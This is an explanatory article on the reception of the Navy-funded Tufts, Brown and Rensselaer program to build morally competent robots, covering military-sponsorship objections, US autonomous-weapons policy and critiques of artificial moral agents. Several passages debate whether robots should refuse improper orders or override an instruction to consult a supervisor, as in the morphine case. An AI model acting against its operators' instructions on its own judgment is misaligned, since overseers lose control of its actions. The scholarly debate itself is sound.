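# Criticism and reception of the Brown and Tufts program to build morally competent robots

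## What the program set out to build

In May 2014 the US Office of Naval Research, which funds science for the Navy, announced a grant for researchers at Tufts University, Brown University and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute to study how to give robots a sense of right and wrong. The researchers called their goal "moral competence", meaning the abilities people use to follow norms, judge each other's conduct and explain their own. A norm is a standard of conduct that a community expects its members to follow and supports with approval, blame or sanction.

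The program belongs to machine ethics, the field that tries to build machines that can reason or act ethically. Some critics objected to its military sponsor. Others argued that nobody should build robots that make moral decisions, or doubted that a robot could be moral just by knowing and following norms.

### HCRI and the Navy grant

The Brown psychologist Bertram Malle helped to lead two separate efforts, and it is easy to mistake one for the other.

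The Humanity Centered Robotics Initiative (HCRI), a group of Brown faculty led by Malle and the computer scientist Michael Littman, formed around 2013. About three years later the university gave it money to hire staff and award seed grants. Brown University's *Robotics initiative gets University support* set out six areas of research, including robots for geology and archaeology, robots for elder care, and "Ethics, Policy, and Security". Much of this had little to do with moral reasoning. HCRI's news page described one project in which Malle and Littman worked with the toy company Hasbro on robotic cats and dogs that would help older people find lost objects and remember their medication. HCRI also studied norms. In a project separate from the Navy's, Malle, Littman and their colleague Joe Austerweil had funding from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to build computational models of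 social and moral norms.

*Now The Military Is Going To Build Robots That Have Morals* (Tucker, 2014) reported that the Navy grant was worth $7.5 million over five years and came through the Department of Defense's Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI). Tufts led the project, with Matthias Scheutz, director of its Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory, as principal investigator. Malle and Selmer Bringsjord, head of cognitive science at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, were co-principal investigators. Rensselaer's *Rensselaer Professors Part of Team Funded To Teach Robots Right From Wrong* (2014) also named two consultants, John Mikhail of Georgetown and Joshua Knobe of Yale.

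HCRI still exists, though it shows few signs of public activity. Baek (2025) reported in *Man + Machine*, a profile of Littman in Brown's alumni magazine, that he still codirected it with Malle, but the newest entry on the HCRI *Events* page seems to date from 2017. Colby College's May 2026 biography, *Bertram F. Malle*, lists moral competence in robots among Malle's research topics and does not mention the initiative.

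### The five components

When Brown University announced the Navy grant in 2014, it published an interview in which Malle explained why robots need morality. He asked readers to imagine a robot that looks after their ailing mother, knows nothing about politeness or respect, and cannot decide whether to give her urgent pain medication when the doctor is out of reach. "Keeping robots amoral would simply be unethical," he concluded. Scheutz made a similar argument based on the harm that amoral robots could do.

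Malle's claim applies only if people build robots that deal with humans and have growing power to make decisions. It is not a reason to build such robots, and some of the program's critics would prefer that people not build them.

*Moral Competence in Social Robots* (Malle and Scheutz, 2014) listed four components that a robot would need. By 2015, Malle and Scheutz had split the first, norms and the language for talking about them, into two, making five.

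Everything else depends on the system of norms. *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2015) describes this system as layered. Concrete rules, such as not eating with one's fingers, serve broader principles, such as politeness to the elderly, which in turn serve abstract values like respect. The order is not fixed, because each setting activates its own group of norms and changes which of them matter most. In *Integrating robot ethics and machine morality* (2015), Malle therefore thinks it pointless to program the whole network in advance. There are too many norms, they conflict, and new situations call for new ones. Robots would have to be "raised, not programmed", in his phrase, learning norms from novels, films and conversations, with people correcting their inferences, and perhaps from long contact with a human community.

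A moral vocabulary lets the robot represent those norms and talk about them. The vocabulary needs words for norms ("fair"), for violations ("reckless") and for responses to violations ("forgive"). Malle's article reports one attempt to work out which words to start with. John Voiklis and colleagues asked 300 people to rate 28 verbs of moral criticism. Each person rated all the verbs on one of twelve properties, such as how intense the critic's emotion was. Two dimensions accounted for most of the differences between the verbs: how intense the criticism was and whether the critic addressed the offender directly. A robot could learn a few typical verbs from each region of this two-dimensional space and treat other words as similar to the nearest ones.

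Moral judgment, which Malle and Scheutz call "moral cognition and affect", is the ability to notice a violation and work out how much blame someone deserves. Suppose a woman called Sharon takes a T-shirt out of a store without paying. About three quarters of people assume she did it on purpose. They become certain if they learn that she was homeless and needed a shirt, but the same act looks like an accident if they learn instead that she forgot to take the shirt off in the fitting room. A robot would have to revise its judgment in the same way, using what it can infer about causes, intentions and what she could have done to prevent the outcome. Malle found little evidence that emotion is necessary for such judgments, so he left open whether a robot without feelings could make them.

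Moral decision making is harder, because an agent that can detect violations of norms cannot necessarily take norms into account when it plans. Malle's example is a cancer patient who begs a robot nurse for more morphine when the supervising doctor cannot be reached. The robot has to set out its options, look for relevant information, weigh values and probabilities, and choose an action that it can still revise. Some skeptics hold that real choice requires a kind of free will that no machine has. Malle replies that most people take free will to mean only the capacity to choose and act without much obstruction. In his view, the robot needs to be able to learn from blame and choose differently next time.

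The last component is moral communication: criticizing others, explaining oneself and refusing improper orders. For instance, a robot on patrol with a police officer might privately warn the officer of an impending violation. Malle expects this to work better than an angry human rebuke, which tends to make people defensive. But he also notes that soldiers often fail to report each other's violations out of loyalty to the unit, and that the unit could reject a robot that did report them. The robot would have to earn trust first and declare openly that it had a duty to report.

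### Competence without a ruling on agency

Much of the earlier writing on machine morality asked whether a robot could be a moral agent, a being that others can hold responsible for what it does. Philosophers had proposed criteria including embodiment, consciousness, a soul and free will. Malle thought these raised more questions than they answered. He preferred to begin with the abilities that people expect of one another and ask which of them a robot could have.

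Moral competence can be partial, which is a practical advantage. A robot might judge people's conduct well but be unfit to make moral decisions of its own, or it might do both but be unable to explain itself. Abilities can also come in degrees, as they do in children, and a care robot may need different abilities from a security robot. On this view, engineers can work on these abilities without anyone having to decide whether a given machine counts as a "full" moral agent.

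It is a sensible way to organize research, but Malle and Scheutz soon return to the question of agency. They predict that people will treat a robot as a moral agent, with some rights and obligations, once they believe it has a system of norms and at least one of the other four components. Malle goes further in his own article, where he writes that responsibility "might shift fully to the robot" if its decisions become independent of its programmers and operators, and that it may be unethical to deny all moral standing to robots with enough moral competence.

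He argues that people blame each other to change future behavior, so blaming a robot makes sense if the robot responds to the critic's reasons, even if it feels nothing. This will not persuade people who tie responsibility to consciousness. They can accept that people will blame robots and that the robots may improve as a result, yet still deny that a robot is responsible for anything.

### What the team promised and what it delivered

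Under the plan, Malle's laboratory would first work out what moral competence consists of in humans and formalize its theory of blame. The computer scientists would turn the results into a computational architecture, the software framework that connects a robot's perception, reasoning, language and action. Malle's group would then test the prototype on people to see whether they would trust its judgments, find its explanations convincing, and leave a loved one in its care.

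Bringsjord contributed the logic. Every decision would pass through a very quick ethical check, and if the check found a problem, the robot would begin slower, more deliberate reasoning. On the project's website, Tufts University described a hierarchy of such systems. The first level would only flag ethically charged situations, the next would combine deduction with analogy, and the higher levels would use more expressive logics. The robot would also produce proofs and arguments to justify its decisions to humans, and the team intended to release much of this as open-source software. The Rensselaer group prepared an early demonstration for a conference in Chicago in May 2014, with one robot that gave in to the temptation of revenge and another whose moral logic prevented it from doing so.

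The best-known early result came from the psychology side. Malle, Scheutz and colleagues gave 316 people, across two experiments, a short story in which four people will die unless someone takes an action that kills one other person. In some versions the one who must decide is a human, in others a robot. Malle's article gives these results:

| Judgment | Human decides | Robot decides |
|---|---|---|
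| Sacrificing one person is permissible | 65% | 78% |
| It was wrong to make the sacrifice | 49% | 13% |
| It was wrong to hold back | 15% | 30% |
| Blame for making the sacrifice (out of 100) | 53.8 | 40.6 |
| Blame for holding back (out of 100) | 18.2 | 31.8 |

People were readier to accept the sacrifice from a robot than from a human. They blamed the human far more for acting than for doing nothing, while their blame for the robot was fairly similar in both cases. If the pattern holds, a designer cannot simply copy human norms into a machine, since people may want robots to follow somewhat different ones. But the participants were reading about an imaginary robot, so the experiment measured their expectations and could not show that any actual robot was morally competent.

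By 2019, when the five years were up, the team had published dozens of papers. The list on the Tufts website covers, among other things, how robots can learn norms in uncertain settings, what they should do when norms conflict, and how they can turn down an instruction appropriately. It also includes theoretical work on the program's own aims, such as a 2016 paper by Thomas Arnold and Scheutz against using a moral version of the Turing test. (A few of the listed papers are older than the grant.)

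The team planned to finish with "rigorous, demanding demonstrations" of robots acting ethically while conditions shifted and values competed. The website still describes these in the future tense and lists no final report. The grant clearly produced a theory, a body of experiments and methods for several separate parts of the problem, but there is much less evidence that the team ever got all five components working together in one robot.

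### Who responded

Most of the detailed criticism came from philosophers and roboticists, who wrote more about Malle's and Scheutz's papers than about the grant. HCRI itself seems to have attracted mainly descriptive coverage, such as The Brown Daily Herald's *HCRI advances technology to solve human problems* (2016).

Journalists reacted to the grant before the team had results to discuss. Smithsonian Magazine presented it as part of the military's growing dependence on robots and asked whether machines could learn morality. Gizmodo's *The Military’s Spending Millions to Build Robots with Morals* said the program "will scare your socks off", but also noted the view that machines might make better decisions than humans because they would stick to the rules of engagement. Malle's own examples in the Brown interview had been an earthquake rescue, a hospital patient and a self-driving car.

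## The Navy grant and the objection to military sponsorship

Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute announced the Navy grant on May 9, 2014, with a story about a robot medic. The robot is taking urgently needed medication to a field hospital when it comes across a Marine with a broken thigh bone, and it must decide whether to delay its mission to help. If it stops, it determines that the Marine could die of internal bleeding without traction on the leg. Traction will be extremely painful, so the robot must also decide whether it may cause that pain.

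The medic carries no weapon, but Tucker reported the grant in the same week that a United Nations meeting in Geneva debated autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Can Killer Robots Learn to Follow the Rules of War?*, Human Rights Watch and officials from a few states, including Cuba, Egypt, Pakistan and the Vatican, wanted a complete ban on robots that are allowed to decide for themselves to kill. Most countries, especially those with the most advanced robots, did not want a complete ban. Ronald Arkin, a Georgia Tech roboticist who thinks robots could obey the rules of war more consistently than soldiers do, debated Noel Sharkey, a robotics expert and longtime critic of armed drones. Neither belonged to the Navy team, but journalists quoted both in their stories about the grant.

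### Early supporters and Sharkey's objection

The AI researcher Steven Omohundro welcomed the grant. He told Tucker that the military was already building systems that would have to make moral decisions, and that people's lives depended on those decisions being made carefully.

Wendell Wallach, who chaired Yale's Technology and Ethics Study Group, explained why such systems might need to reason. If an operator can foresee every situation a robot will meet, the operator can program a suitable response to each, which Wallach calls operational morality. A robot that enters unforeseen situations needs some ethical reasoning of its own, which he calls functional morality. He distinguished both from full moral agency. Bringsjord gave much the same reason for the Navy project, saying that no finite set of rules could anticipate "every possible scenario in the world of war". Wallach supported the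 research but was not sure the problem could be solved.

In one of his two objections, Sharkey predicted that the team would not end up with a moral robot, because morality requires understanding others and knowing what it is to suffer. He said a robot with ethical rules "won't really care". Whether morality requires feeling is a philosophical question, and the answer does not depend on who pays for the research.

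Sharkey's other objection was to how the military might use the results. He did not object to a robot that schedules help for wounded soldiers, which he called a good example, but he would find it "deeply troubling" if the military extended such a system to weapons that decide for themselves whom to kill. This is narrower than an objection to all military funding, since it would allow the Navy to pay for a robot medic.

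Paul Bello, the Navy's program officer for the grant, did not rule out what Sharkey feared. He told Tucker that the systems he had in mind would mostly serve in first response, search and rescue, and medicine, and that even an unarmed robot might have to choose whom to evacuate first. But he added that "we can't take the idea of in-theater robots completely off the table." Robots in a war zone could include medical robots or weapons, and Bello did not take this obvious chance to exclude weapons.

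### From the medic to the weapon

The team meant its methods to be general, so in principle the military could move them from one kind of robot to another. Scheutz argued in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures* that any ordinary decision can turn into a moral dilemma, whatever type of robot has to make it. He therefore wanted engineers to build moral competence deep into the software that controls all autonomous robots. His list of future uses runs from assistive robots in health care to combat robots.

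Scheutz did not explain how a combat robot would fit this scheme. His military example is a transport vehicle that decides not to go back behind enemy lines for missing soldiers because it already has wounded people on board. His example of a principle that might override any calculation of costs and benefits is that killing a person is never acceptable, a rule that a combat robot could hardly follow.

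Malle's examples in his 2014 interview were all civilian, but his academic writing also considered a robot serving in a military unit.

Other writers have since applied the team's ideas to weapons. *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, a philosopher's essay in The Gradient, draws on Malle and Scheutz to argue that a useful military robot would have to learn from its mistakes, and so would need to understand and respond to human blame. The essay argues that a robot with this ability could be morally responsible for a war crime. It ends with a worry nearly opposite to Sharkey's, that armies might deploy autonomous robots without making them sensitive to moral considerations at all.

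Reason's *The Problem of Military Robot Ethics*, a commentary from May 2014, doubted that a moral system for war could work. It argued that rules against harming people would be no use to a robot that is helping to fight, and that people disagree too much about the ethics of war for anyone to program the answers. This is a real difficulty for the project, because Scheutz had described moral competence in terms of laws and conventions "on which humans tend to agree", and people agree on far fewer of these in war than in a nursing home.

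Much of the dispute is about whether armed autonomous robots are inevitable. Scheutz thought it unrealistic to ban the deployment of autonomous robots, and concluded that making them morally competent was the only way left to minimize the harm they do. But he was writing about all autonomous robots, while the campaigners in Geneva wanted to ban only those that kill.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow, a founding member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, denied that such weapons were inevitable. In *EIA Interview with Robert Sparrow on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2016), he acknowledged that submarines had become a normal part of war after many people condemned them, but said that public outrage had helped produce a fairly solid consensus against poison gas. If governments can still prohibit armed autonomous robots, Scheutz's argument gives them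 no reason to build morally competent ones.

Neither Malle nor Scheutz seems to have answered Sharkey directly. There is no sign that the military has put the team's software into a weapon. Still, Sharkey had good reason to worry, because the Navy had left that possibility open and Scheutz had combat robots in mind.

### How people judge a machine that kills

Tucker suggested that researchers might calm public anger over armed drones if they could prove that robots can do "moral math". He seems to have meant this as a possible benefit of the research, but a critic could also take it as a warning that the word "moral" would help the military win acceptance for weapons that people would otherwise reject. Nobody he quoted made that objection to the grant, although the philosophers Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins later criticized the use of "moral" for machines that are merely safe.

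Members of the team did study how people react to lethal machines. *AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2017) reports three surveys about a missile strike on a terrorist compound. Launching the missile would endanger a child's life, while canceling the strike would protect the child but risk a terrorist attack. The researchers told participants that a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an artificial intelligence had to decide.

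About 72% of people were comfortable making moral judgments about the AI, but only 51% were comfortable making them about the drone. Those who were comfortable held humans and machines to the same norm, and more than 80% of them said that the agent should launch the missile. The 80% figure leaves out nearly half of the people who read about the drone, some of whom may have been uncomfortable because they thought a drone should not be making such a decision.

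Participants blamed humans and machines differently, depending on what the agent decided. Malle and colleagues think this is because people see a human pilot as part of a social structure but are less likely to see a machine that way. For example, a pilot might cite a superior's orders, but people may not accept the same excuse from a drone.

In *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, Scheutz and Malle returned to the team's dilemma about sacrificing one person to save four. They asked 199 people recruited online about a runaway train in a coal mine. A repairman or a repair robot can send the train onto a side track, where it will hit and kill a lone miner. The collision slows the train and saves the four miners on board, so the lone miner's death is a means of saving them, whereas in the team's earlier story it was a side effect.

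In the earlier experiment, people had accepted the sacrifice more readily from a robot than from a human. In this one, neither their judgments of wrongness nor their blame differed between the two. Of those judging the first agent they read about, 36% called it wrong to sacrifice the miner and 16% called it wrong to do nothing. Average blame, out of 100, was 41.6 for acting and 21.5 for doing nothing.

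However, the result is fragile. Each participant then judged the other agent, and the order affected the answers. When people judged the robot first, 33% said its sacrifice of the miner was wrong, but only 24% said so when they had just judged a human. Scheutz and Malle also warned that the new story placed more emphasis on saving lives, which might explain part of the change.

In *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, a chapter in a book on lethal autonomous weapons, Malle and Scheutz (2021) summarized this line of research. They concluded that many people are willing to make moral judgments about a machine's life-and-death decisions, and that people apply the same norms to humans and machines when asked how each should decide.

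These experiments compared machines with humans, not a robot described as moral with the same robot described differently, so they cannot show whether the label makes an armed robot easier to accept. But the researchers hoped to learn what a robot must do for its actions to be "(maximally) acceptable to humans". Engineers could use that knowledge to restrain a lethal machine, though a military could also use it to make one more popular.

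### The sponsor's influence on the research

A sponsor can shape a field by funding some questions and not others. No critic seems to have raised this objection to the Brown and Tufts grant in particular. Sparrow came closest in Ethics & International Affairs, writing that military programs fund "the vast majority" of cutting-edge robotics research. But he was explaining how he came to write about weapons, and did not accuse the researchers of bias.

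*Degrees of Freedom* (Williams, 2025), a roboticist's critique of his field, examines how robotics reinforces what he calls white patriarchal power structures. The description of the book on his laboratory's website mentions how robots look, how they perceive people and where people deploy them, but not military funding or the Navy grant.

DARPA, another part of the military, was also interested in this work. It had funded research on norms by Malle, Littman and Austerweil, and in 2017 it published an article about Malle's work. Polhemus (2017) explained in *DARPA Looks At New Work From HCRI And Bertram Malle* that the researchers had built an algorithm that uses data from humans to identify the norms in a situation new to the AI. A robot nurse or a robot on patrol could use this ability, and we cannot tell from DARPA's interest which use it had in mind.

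Some of the team's papers carry a disclaimer that their opinions are not necessarily the sponsor's. This is a reasonable answer to the suspicion that the Navy dictated conclusions, but not to the concern that it influenced which questions the team studied. The survey about a missile strike may reflect a military interest, but it may equally reflect the public argument about killer robots, which was going on anyway. Most of the other topics, such as how a robot should refuse an order or what it should do when norms conflict, matter just as much for civilian robots. The charge of undue influence is plausible in general, but there is little evidence for it here.

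### What US policy allows

In 2014 several journalists wrote incorrectly that the United States had banned autonomous weapons, a step that would have given Sharkey less to worry about. Tucker reported that the military "prohibits lethal fully autonomous robots", and Smithsonian magazine wrote that a human has to "call the shots". Reason magazine repeated the claim.

The journalists were summarizing a Defense Department directive from November 2012, and they overstated its restrictions. The directive barred semi-autonomous weapons from choosing new targets if they lost contact with their operators. But it let autonomous weapons under human supervision defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by selecting and attacking targets other than people. It also allowed other lethal autonomous weapons if senior officials approved them.

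Gubrud (2012), in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, wrote within a week of the directive's release and more accurately read it as presuming that the United States would develop and use autonomous weapons. Tucker's own article quoted the scholar Heather Roff, who complained that the decision to field them would not reach the secretary of defense, but under a ban there would have been no such decision to make.

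The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". With some exceptions, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, so the robot medic would be exempt. If someone later built the medic's moral reasoning software into a weapon, the directive would cover the weapon, but it would not have required a review of the software before then.

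Autonomous weapons must also comply with the ethical principles for AI the department adopted in February 2020. These call for AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The responsibility principle applies to the department's personnel, and none of the five calls for machines that can reason about right and wrong.

In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (2026), a department official likewise placed responsibility with "the human operator and the chain of command, not within the software itself". Malle, by contrast, suggested that responsibility might one day shift fully to the robot. The official also said that, under the directive, a human had always been "in the loop". Yet the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention, and it allows the department to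 approve such weapons.

According to *Defining Autonomy*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version by early December. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that selects targets and directs force, as well as the drones and missiles that carry out the attack. Under that definition, a program that applied norms to the choice of targets could itself count as a weapon.

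Liang (2026) reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that a Senate committee had approved a bill that emphasizes human judgment but also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who wrote some of its provisions, told NOTUS that "lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm". Sharkey had made a similar point about the Navy grant 12 years earlier.

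Without waiting for the new rules, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans in September 2026 for an Autonomous Warfare Command that would bring the military's scattered drone programs together. Planners want it to begin operating by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Their mission statement for the command focuses on building large numbers of cost-effective unmanned systems quickly and does not mention moral reasoning. For now, armed robots with no moral competence look like a nearer prospect than the extension of the medic's software that Sharkey warned about.

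## Van Wynsberghe and Robbins's case against artificial moral agents

Noel Sharkey worried about moral reasoning software in weapons. Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins, then at Delft University of Technology, opposed it in civilian robots as well. *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018) examines the reasons machine ethicists give for building artificial moral agents (AMAs). Van Wynsberghe and Robbins define an AMA as a robot that reasons morally about a situation without real-time human input, and whose reasoning goes beyond safety and security. A robot with all five of Malle and Scheutz's components of moral competence would fit this definition.

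In the paper, which appeared in print in 2019, van Wynsberghe and Robbins examine whether anyone has given a good reason to build artificial moral agents (AMAs), not whether it can be done. They say they found six reasons in the literature, but they discuss seven: that AMAs are inevitable, that they would prevent harm, that complex robots need moral reasoning, that moral reasoning would win public trust, that it would stop people from misusing robots, that machines could reason better than we do, and that building AMAs would teach us about morality. They reject all seven and conclude that machine ethicists now bear the burden of proof.

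Two replies went through the reasons one by one. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), eight machine ethicists and commentators wrote separate answers and often disagreed. Formosa and Ryan gave the fullest defense of AMAs in *Making Moral Machines* (2021).

### Scheutz's argument from harm

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins use quotations from Scheutz against his own position when they discuss inevitability and harm. Scheutz's argument uses a scale devised by the philosopher James Moor. A coffeemaker is an "ethical impact agent" because it can please or burn its owner. A robot with built-in precautions, such as software for avoiding obstacles, is an "implicit ethical agent". An "explicit ethical agent" represents norms or principles and reasons with them.

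Scheutz thinks precautions will fail because designers cannot foresee every situation. For example, a robot vacuum could start up while a cat is sitting on it, and the cat could sprain its ankle jumping off. Or a warehouse robot could stop suddenly to avoid a worker who was about to dash past, and the worker could run into it.

Scheutz works through the obvious remedy, adding rules, and finds a new problem at each step. If a designer forbids a harmful action in a certain situation, the robot may do nothing, which can also be wrong. The designer can forbid inaction too and tell the robot to choose the best permissible action, but sometimes no action is permissible. If the robot then falls back on the action with the highest utility, a numerical score of how well each option serves its goals, the score may leave out moral harm. Including moral harm raises the problem of how to weigh it against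 practical drawbacks. A robot might calculate that carrying a badly wounded person to the hospital would use too much energy, and call for help and wait instead. Often the robot will lack the right numbers or the time to work them out.

Scheutz thinks people get through such situations by reasoning about obligations, norms and values, and that robots should do something similar. He makes a good case that a few extra rules will not be enough in a home or a hospital, but he is less convincing on whether explicit moral reasoning would do better. The vacuum hurt the cat because it did not detect the cat, and moral reasoning would not have fixed that. Scheutz himself lists how to detect a morally charged situation among the unsolved problems.

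### Kettles, phones and robot vacuums

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask which machines would not need ethics if any everyday decision can become morally charged. Factory robots have injured and killed people, so they would have to become artificial moral agents. If harm includes the misuse of personal data, so would every connected device in the house, including the television, the phone, the fridge and the kettle. They call this conclusion "simply untenable".

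Extending Scheutz's argument to a kettle is untenable, but he is not committed to doing so, because his premise is about decisions and a kettle makes none. He would class it with the coffeemaker. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins notice that he assumes an autonomous robot, but they drop that condition when they discuss the kettle. A phone is a less clear case, since some of its software does choose between actions.

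Scheutz's own vacuum cleaner would have been a better example for van Wynsberghe and Robbins. It makes simple choices, so his argument seems to require that it be morally competent, yet a sensor that detects weight on the lid would protect the cat just as well. In *The Case for Explicit Ethical Agents* (2017), Scheutz still called for moral competence in all cognitive systems meant for human social settings.

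Formosa and Ryan retreat to the more defensible position that only some of the machines that could harm people should be AMAs. They agree that a toaster needs only to be safe. Their main example of a machine that should be an AMA is the self-driving car.

### Moral situations and moral roles

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins's more important objection to the inevitability claim is that being in a morally charged situation is different from having a moral role. A therapy dog in a home for the elderly is in such a situation. People train it to be safe and reliable, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics.

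Van Wynsberghe and Robbins's main example is Corti, an AI system that analyzes emergency calls for patterns in the caller's breathing and speech that are associated with heart attacks. It passes the result to the operator, who decides what to do. Lives are at stake, but the operator keeps the moral role and the responsibility. They therefore see no reason to think that people will inevitably hand moral decisions to robots, even if robots are certain to enter hospitals and homes.

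Van Wynsberghe and Robbins respond directly to the Brown and Tufts team. In *Think and Do the Right Thing*, Scheutz and Malle wrote that robots in human societies "will inevitably face morally charged situations" and therefore need to be able to handle them. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins can accept that robots will face such situations while rejecting the conclusion that robots need to be able to handle them.

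Poulsen's co-author Fabio Fossa objects that Corti is the wrong example, because it is not autonomous. He argues that if a task takes moral judgment when a person does it, anyone who automates the whole task has given a machine a moral role, whether they meant to or not. For him, a fair test would be an emergency service with no human operators. Fossa accepts that people could forbid such a service, but thinks it naïve to expect them to decide on purely moral grounds.

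At this point the dispute is mostly about what people will choose to automate, and "inevitable" is too strong a word for a prediction about that. The roboticist Alan Winfield, another of Poulsen's co-authors, agrees with van Wynsberghe and Robbins that AMAs are not inevitable. Sison and Redín (2021) also agree in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, pointing out that legislators could require a human to stay in control. They also cite a forecast that self-driving cars were 30 years away, which looks wrong now that Waymo's cars are on the road.

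Formosa and Ryan reply that nobody can consult a human in the second before a crash, so a self-driving car has to choose whom to endanger. This shows that the car must act on its own, but not that it must reason about ethics as it does. Alejandro Rosas, who defends artificial moral agents in Poulsen and colleagues, thinks that the law should settle such dilemmas and that the cars should most likely be implicit ethical agents, with people doing the moral reasoning beforehand.

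### "Moral" as a Trojan horse

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins quote Scheutz's conclusion that only morally competent robots can minimize harm, but their quotation lacks a qualification found in his preprint, "short of prohibiting the deployment of autonomous robots". Their argument, however, is mainly about the options between prohibition and moral competence, which Scheutz passes over quickly. Engineers have always dealt with dangerous machines by making them safer or limiting where people use them. Lawn mowers have guards, elevator doors have sensors, and people do not use chainsaws in daycare centers.

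Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that if the aim is to prevent harm, the subject is safety, and the word "moral" is a "trojan horse", a phrase they take from a 2012 article by Noel Sharkey on robot warfare. They say the word brings in human ideas that have nothing to do with how a computer works, and leads people to believe that the robot cares about them. In their view, this may help companies sell robots, but it deceives the buyers. They want machine ethicists either to explain what makes their machines moral as well as safe, or to call them safe robots.

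Several people have since explained why it is not enough for a robot to be safe. Fossa imagines a patient of sound mind who decides to stop eating, and a care robot that keeps feeding her. Even if the robot never hurts her, many people would think it was doing something wrong. Formosa and Ryan describe three kinds of case: when a robot could prevent harm but does nothing, when it must weigh one person's safety against another's, and when safety conflicts with another value, such as a patient's right to refuse medicine.

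Sison and Redín answer that engineers could build a separate rescue robot for the first kind, and that the other two arise only if people give machines those jobs. Their reply is reasonable, but in making it they give up the claim that "moral" just means "safe" and return to the argument about roles.

The charge fits Malle and Scheutz poorly. Their norms include politeness and respect, so a robot nurse could be safe and still violate them by insulting its patients. Scheutz's 2017 article likewise treats morality as ranging from basic etiquette to law. The worry about deception is harder to dismiss, because a buyer who hears that a robot is "moral" may well expect it to care. Susan and Michael Anderson, who build ethical robots, agree that it is wrong to fool vulnerable people into thinking a robot has feelings for them.

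### The patient who asks for morphine

Malle's robot nurse, whose patient begs for morphine while the doctor is out of reach, is a good test of both positions. In a similar example from Scheutz, an elderly person in excruciating pain asks a care robot for medication, but the robot has orders to consult its supervisor first and the wireless connection is down. Scheutz specifies that the drug would do no harm, so the patient would suffer needlessly if the robot followed its orders.

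Malle and Scheutz would equip the robot to decide. Scheutz suggests that a human carer would consider how severe the pain was and whether they could justify breaking the rule afterwards. He wants the robot to be able to weigh its obligations in a similar way.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins do not discuss the case, but what they say about Corti suggests an answer. The robot could monitor the patient and raise the alarm, while a person kept control of the morphine. If nobody responds, the fault lies with whoever left a patient in severe pain dependent on one doctor and one connection, and the remedy is a second doctor on call. Hospitals also have pumps that let patients give themselves pain relief, up to a limit set by a clinician, without any moral reasoning by a machine.

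This is the more cautious policy, since too much morphine can stop a person's breathing. Scheutz avoids that danger by making the drug harmless, but this weakens his example, because a doctor who knows a drug is harmless can approve it in advance with a standing order. Malle's version is harder to solve that way.

Even if the robot is kept out of the decision, someone still has to choose beforehand what it will do when nobody answers. If they choose to withhold the drug, the patient suffers. Finding a second doctor may also be difficult. The Andersons defend care robots partly because there are too few human carers, but even they would not let machines act alone where people disagree about the ethics. In their example of a patient who asks for a fourth glass of wine, the robot may need to contact the doctor, which is impossible in Malle's example.

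Van Wynsberghe and Robbins have the better policy for hospitals that can guarantee someone will answer. The case for Malle's robot depends on places that cannot guarantee this, where it matters a great deal whether the robot's judgment is good enough to trust with morphine.

### The remaining reasons

The argument from complexity is that engineers cannot predict what a sophisticated robot will do, so it needs moral competence to govern itself. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would instead restrict where the robot operates. Nobody can predict the next move of AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, but this is harmless because it only plays Go. Robbins later suggested that self-driving cars might need zones of their own, without pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan reply that this would leave everyone outside the zones exposed to human drivers, who are more dangerous, and that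 a person or animal could still get into a zone. A care robot would be just as hard to fence off, because it has to work among people to be useful.

The critics are largely right about public trust. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that people rely on machines but trust other people, and that the public needs transparency from designers and standards for their work. They also find it inconsistent to call robots unpredictable and then ask people to trust them. Formosa and Ryan concede that moral reasoning could reduce trust by making a robot harder to predict. Winfield doubts that it would increase trust, and would prefer a robot that can answer questions such as "what would you do if I fell down?" Malle's program had a similar aim in its work on moral communication, which could be useful even in a robot that makes no moral decisions.

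Preventing misuse is an even weaker reason to build artificial moral agents. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins imagine a woman who tries to escape a violent partner after drinking, but her car detects the alcohol and will not start. They ask how anyone should program the car. Formosa and Ryan answer that an ordinary alcohol lock would also strand her, without considering her situation. However, giving a robot ethical rules creates another danger. Winfield reports that he and a colleague made an ethical robot competitive or aggressive by changing less than one line of code.

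Some machine ethicists hope that robots will reason better than people because they are impartial and never tire. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that nobody could confirm this without an agreed standard of moral truth, that good judgment may require emotion, and that people who leave moral decisions to machines may lose the skill of making such decisions themselves. Formosa and Ryan think a car could still do better than a driver in an emergency, because the driver only has time to react by instinct. Little of this debate applies to Scheutz's proposal, which calls for robots that resolve moral problems "in human-like ways".

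The last reason is that building AMAs would improve our understanding of morality. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that people do not reason by applying ethical theories, so programming a theory into a computer teaches us little about human morality. That may be true of some projects, but the Brown and Tufts team started from experiments on how people assign blame, which is the kind of evidence van Wynsberghe and Robbins recommend.

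### The proposed moratorium

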